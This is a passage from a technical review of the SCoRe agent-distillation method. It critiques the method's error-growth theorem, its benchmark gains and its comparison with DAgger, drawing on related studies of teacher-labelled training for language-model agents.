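Imitation gives a student little incentive to act better than its teacher. A reward for the final answer provides one, because any route that works can earn it. The clearest example comes from four "deep search" benchmarks, which require longer research on the web. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student averaged 22.8 on them after cloning, 25.4 after training on corrected runs and 30.5 after reinforcement learning, compared with 27.3 for the teacher. However, the teacher was an older model with no training on these tasks, so the student surpassed only the teacher's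 prompted performance, which may be well below what the teacher could have learned to do.

Lyu and colleagues also looked at tasks the student had failed even with five corrections. Success on these "hard-to-teach" tasks rose from 0 to 17–20% after fine-tuning on corrected runs and to 24–26% after reinforcement learning. In the 2025 version, which reports on 200 mathematics problems left out of training, the figures were 17.3% and 24.3%.

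A task that is too hard to teach today may be within reach once the student has learned from other tasks. But the starting success rate of 0 exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers selected tasks the student had failed, and it would probably have solved a few of them by luck on a second try. Its success rate on new attempts would be a fairer baseline. The further rise from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem.

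### The theorem

Lyu and colleagues argue that correcting first errors reduces the growth of mistakes from $H^2$ to $H$, where $H$ is again the number of steps. For cloning they use the familiar quadratic bound, here $\tfrac{1}{2}H(H-1)\epsilon$, which assumes an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ per step in the teacher's states. The theorem for SCoRe assumes the same limit in the student's own states and concludes that

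$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + H\epsilon.$$

With eight steps and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the two bounds are 1.4 and 0.4.

The improvement comes entirely from the assumption, also made by DAgger's theorem, that the student rarely disagrees with its teacher in its own states. The proof uses nothing about first errors or corrections, so it applies equally to any student that meets this assumption. SCoRe may not produce such a student. It collects runs only from the initial student, with no new ones as the student changes. More importantly, each correction deletes the mistake from the history, whereas a student working alone must continue from a history that contains its mistake. SCoRe's fine-tuning data are meant to contain no such histories, while DAgger's contain many. The reinforcement-learning phase partly makes up for this, because the student must then continue from any mistakes it makes after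 the starting point.

The proof also has a gap when the cost is anything other than disagreement with the expert. It assumes that wherever the learner picks the expert's action, the learner's expected cost is no higher than the expert's, but the two may be in different states. Suppose a learner driving on a ten-step road has a 1% chance at each step of going over a cliff, and every step from then on costs 1. After the fall, the learner and the expert both go straight, so the chance that they disagree is at most 1% at each step. The theorem would limit the extra cost to 0.1, but it is about 0.53. DAgger's theorem covers this case by including recoverability, which gives a bound of $uH\epsilon$.

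The theorem holds if the cost is the number of disagreements. It also holds for a task with a single cost of at most 1 at the end, because then $u$ can't exceed 1. All of SCoRe's benchmarks are such tasks, since only the final answer counts. But cloning also has a linear bound when the only cost comes at the end, since at most a fraction $H\epsilon$ of its runs contain a mistake. The contrast between $H^2$ and $H$ therefore doesn't apply to the tasks on which Lyu and colleagues tested their method.

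### Whether DAgger suits language-model agents

The 2025 version of the paper covers DAgger and HG-DAgger in one sentence. It says they reduce exposure bias but are "teacher-led" and often produce runs that don't match the student's ability. The 2026 version calls them "strictly teacher-led" and adds an appendix on why DAgger isn't directly applicable to language-model agents. The further reasons given there are that DAgger relies on judging actions locally, one state at a time, and assumes the expert's labels are correct.

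Neither version includes an experiment with DAgger. The nearest comparison in the 2026 version is with on-policy distillation, which averaged 24.2 on the deep search tasks, against 30.5 for SCoRe. Most of that gap comes from reinforcement learning, since corrected runs alone reached 25.4. On-policy distillation is also a poor substitute for DAgger, which did clearly better in the controlled test by Gao and colleagues.

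The objection about local judgement has some merit. An expert driver can usually see at once that the car should turn left, but a step in a long piece of reasoning or research may look sensible and still not lead to an answer. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that, in text generation, only a check of the finished response shows whether its beginning had already failed.

Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, provide the best evidence on this question, and it supports both sides. In their experiments with on-policy distillation for agents, the teacher's token scores tended not to penalize delays, such as checking the same place again, because each one is reasonable in isolation. Students trained on these scores kept running out of turns. When Zhao and Yu showed the teacher one of its own successful continuations from the same point, its scores did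 penalize the delays. Teachers retrained to score this way without seeing the continuation produced students that outperformed those from the best of three rival methods by an average of 12.8 points.

But the same teacher often chose good actions when it acted instead of scoring. Zhao and Yu had it take over at the points where it disagreed most with the student. The table shows how often the teacher and the student each finished the task from those points.

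| Environment | Student continues | Teacher takes over |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 39.9% | 44.2% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks) | 18.6% | 27.5% |

DAgger has the teacher supply an action rather than a score, so it relies on the ability that held up better in this test. The teacher never has to decide whether the student's step was wrong, whereas SCoRe's teacher has to find the earliest wrong step in the whole run. Hindsight and the correct answer make this easier, but a misplaced correction may help little. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) found that a written critique shifted a model's scores towards fixing an error only if it pointed to the step that people had marked as the first mistake.

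The table also supports the worry about trusting the teacher's labels. Even where the teacher did best, more than half of its takeovers failed. Plain DAgger would have stored all of its actions as correct, so SCoRe's outcome check is an advantage here. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar problem in mathematics, where teachers became much less likely to reach the right answer as they had to continue from more of a student's failed solution. In Gao and colleagues' study, the teacher also overlooked earlier mistakes more often in the student's histories than in its own, although it dealt with the ones it noticed about equally well.

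However, bad labels don't seem to be common enough to make DAgger fail. DAgger-style training beat cloning and on-policy distillation on average in studies by Li and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, though neither study tested individual labels. Li and colleagues' result is weaker evidence for plain DAgger, because their teacher controlled most turns and seldom had to respond to a long series of student mistakes. Gao and colleagues' result is little evidence about the capability gap, because their teacher was a copy of the student with extra advice. Together, the studies show that DAgger can work for language-model agents, but not that it would beat SCoRe, because nobody has compared the two on the same tasks.

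The choice between SCoRe and DAgger may depend mainly on the task. SCoRe needs a known answer for every training task and has to restart the run from the middle after each correction. Both are easy when the student is solving an equation or searching the web in at most eight steps. In a software repair with dozens of turns, restarting would require restoring the files to their earlier state, and the teacher would have to find the first wrong turn in a long record where many turns are merely unhelpful. DAgger needs neither known answers nor restarts, but the teacher has to label every turn, including those the student would have got right.
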